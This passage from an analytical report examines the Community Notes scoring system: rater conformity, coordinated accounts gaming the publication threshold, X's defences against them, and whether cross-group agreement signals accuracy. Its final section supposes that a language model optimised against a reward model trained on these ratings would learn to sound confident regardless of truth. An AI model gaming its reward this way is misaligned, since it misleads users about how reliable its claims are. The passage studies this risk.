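At ρ = 1 people report exactly what they think, and at lower values they lean towards the verdict they expect. Suppose everyone in group A considers a note helpful, and group B's average judgement is 0.60. If both groups report honestly, the overall average is 0.80 and the intercept is 0.30, which is too low for publication. If ρ is 0.5 instead, whether the note is published depends only on the verdict people expect. When everyone expects it to pass, group B's average rating rises to 0.80 and the intercept reaches 0.40, enough for publication. When everyone expects it to fail, the average ratings drop to 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and the intercept is −0.10, low enough for "not helpful" under the pilot's rules.

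Conformity also distorts the inferred viewpoints. A rater who hides disagreement looks more central than they are, and a note that divides people looks less divisive. Alimohammadi and colleagues found changes of this kind when they compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022:

- The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent.
- Those raters' average distance from zero fell from 0.522 to 0.413, although the published margins of error are wide enough to overlap.
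- Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Raters on the smaller side also appeared to avoid controversy. The share of their ratings given to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. The share of posts whose first note was eventually rated helpful rose from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent on controversial subjects, but from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent on others. Both rose partly because the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about that time. If minority raters stay silent to conform, even more ratings will be missing.

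The study is observational, and other things changed besides the reward for agreement. The notes contributors saw may have been less partisan in the later period, which would also weaken the link between viewpoint and rating. But the shift was larger among people who had experienced the change in rules than among newcomers, so a change in the pool of raters is less likely to explain the whole effect.

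One proposal is to stop rewarding agreement and give more weight to raters whose behaviour is stable. The method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from the model's predictions, then refits it with more weight on the predictable raters. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep their influence if they do so consistently. In tests on later ratings, the method reduced the average prediction error by 5.7 per cent and the median error by 28 per cent. But predictable raters are not necessarily careful, since a partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is also very predictable.

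### Coordinated accounts

A bridging model estimates people's views only from their ratings, so accounts under common control can appear to hold different views. If those accounts then support the same note, the model wrongly counts their coordinated ratings as agreement between opponents.

Selvam and colleagues used notes less than two weeks old to estimate how many such a group could affect. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings could push between 7.0 and 10.7 per cent over the publication threshold, depending on how widely the accounts' apparent viewpoints differ. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27 to 32 per cent, because many were already close to passing. So few ratings could not push any note with a score below −0.05 over the threshold.

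Coordinated raters can also remove good notes. In research cited by the Oversight Board, bad raters making up 5 to 20 per cent of all raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

The estimates by Selvam and colleagues cover only the core model and assume that nobody else responds. In practice, a published note attracts new ratings that can reverse the result, and X has additional defences:

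- It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low must wait for more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line.
- It recalculates scores using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the original.

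The last defence, which came from the study itself, works because people cannot easily arrange to be asked about a particular note. If the system asked a random 1 per cent of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number of them chosen. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, which gave them access to the production system but also an interest in showing that it is safe. The researchers don't report how often real groups have tried such manipulation. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected none on its platforms, but the Board could not establish whether Meta's safeguards were adequate.

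Most of these defences slow publication or require more ratings, which worsens the problem of missing ratings. Small language communities have the fewest ratings to spare, but Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering the threshold for them, because that is where a coordinated group could reach it most easily.

### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Approval from opposing groups can be evidence that a note is accurate, but the evidence is weaker if the groups make the same mistakes. Suppose half of proposed notes are accurate, and each of two groups approves 70 per cent of the accurate notes and 20 per cent of the inaccurate ones. If one group approves a note, the probability that it is accurate is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 78 per cent.

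The second group's approval adds the most information when the two groups make different errors. The table assumes that the groups judge accurate notes independently, so both approve 0.70 × 0.70 = 49 per cent of them.

| How the groups' errors are related | Inaccurate notes both approve | Chance that a note both approve is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The second group rejects most inaccurate notes that the first approves | 1% | 98% |
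| The errors are independent | 4% | 92% |
| The groups share many errors | 12% | 80% |

Political opponents may be close to the first row when a false note favours one side, because the other side has a reason to look for the mistake. They may be close to the last row when both sides believe the same rumour, rely on the same mistaken news report or share a prejudice. Conformity has a similar effect, because the second group's approval may only reflect its guess about the verdict. Coordinated accounts may provide no independent evidence, even if their viewpoints appear to differ.

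Experiments suggest that politically balanced crowds can judge accuracy well. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 study by Jennifer Allen and colleagues in which small, balanced groups of laypeople matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. They also cite 2020 research that found crowds' judgements of credibility were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts.

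Chuai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, by Matthew Allen and others, as evidence that the algorithm selects accurate notes for X to display. The study examined notes on misinformation about COVID vaccines, a subject on which reviewers can consult a large body of medical research. Its results may not extend to breaking news or disputed political claims.

Such studies estimate how many displayed notes are accurate. They reveal little about how many accurate notes stay hidden, and the figure of 74 per cent suggests that this is the larger problem. Comparing notes with fact-checkers' verdicts is also an imperfect test of accuracy, since a note's author may have copied the fact-checker's conclusion. The Oversight Board reports that professional fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most often. If platforms stop funding fact-checkers, the accuracy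 of notes could fall even if the scoring method stays the same.

### Errors that a reward model could inherit

The studies of these errors examined ratings of notes, so the effects on a reward model trained on the same ratings can only be inferred. The delay should disappear, since a reward model can score a text immediately. The gaps in the ratings would remain, so the model would have little to learn from in small languages. Much of what it learned would come from a few people, because the busiest 1 per cent of raters on X cast 23 per cent of all ratings. A developer who labelled every displayed note a success would include the 30 per cent that later lost their status.

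The error from using the wrong dividing line would probably carry over in full to a reward model. Suppose the model predicts ratings for simulated contributors who differ only in political position. Given the uneven turnout in the vaccine example, it would predict 92 per cent approval of the agency note on both the left and the right. Training would then encourage similar notes even though most distrustful readers reject them.

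A reward model would likewise learn to predict the ratings people gave, including those that conceal disagreement. Ratings from coordinated accounts might already be in its training data, and new ones could enter when the developer retrained it, although the accounts could not vote on a finished model's predictions. X's defences would not remove those ratings if the developer trained on the unfiltered public data.

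Training could also weaken the link between agreement and accuracy. People on opposing sides often make different mistakes, but a single reward model that predicts both sides' ratings may misjudge them for the same reason. If it overestimates how much people like a confident tone, it will overestimate approval on both the left and the right. A language model trained to raise the predicted score would then learn to sound confident, whether or not its claims were true. Using a separate reward model for each side would help less if both started from the same language model. New ratings from people on both sides could show that the predicted approval was too high, but they would not reveal errors that both sides accept.
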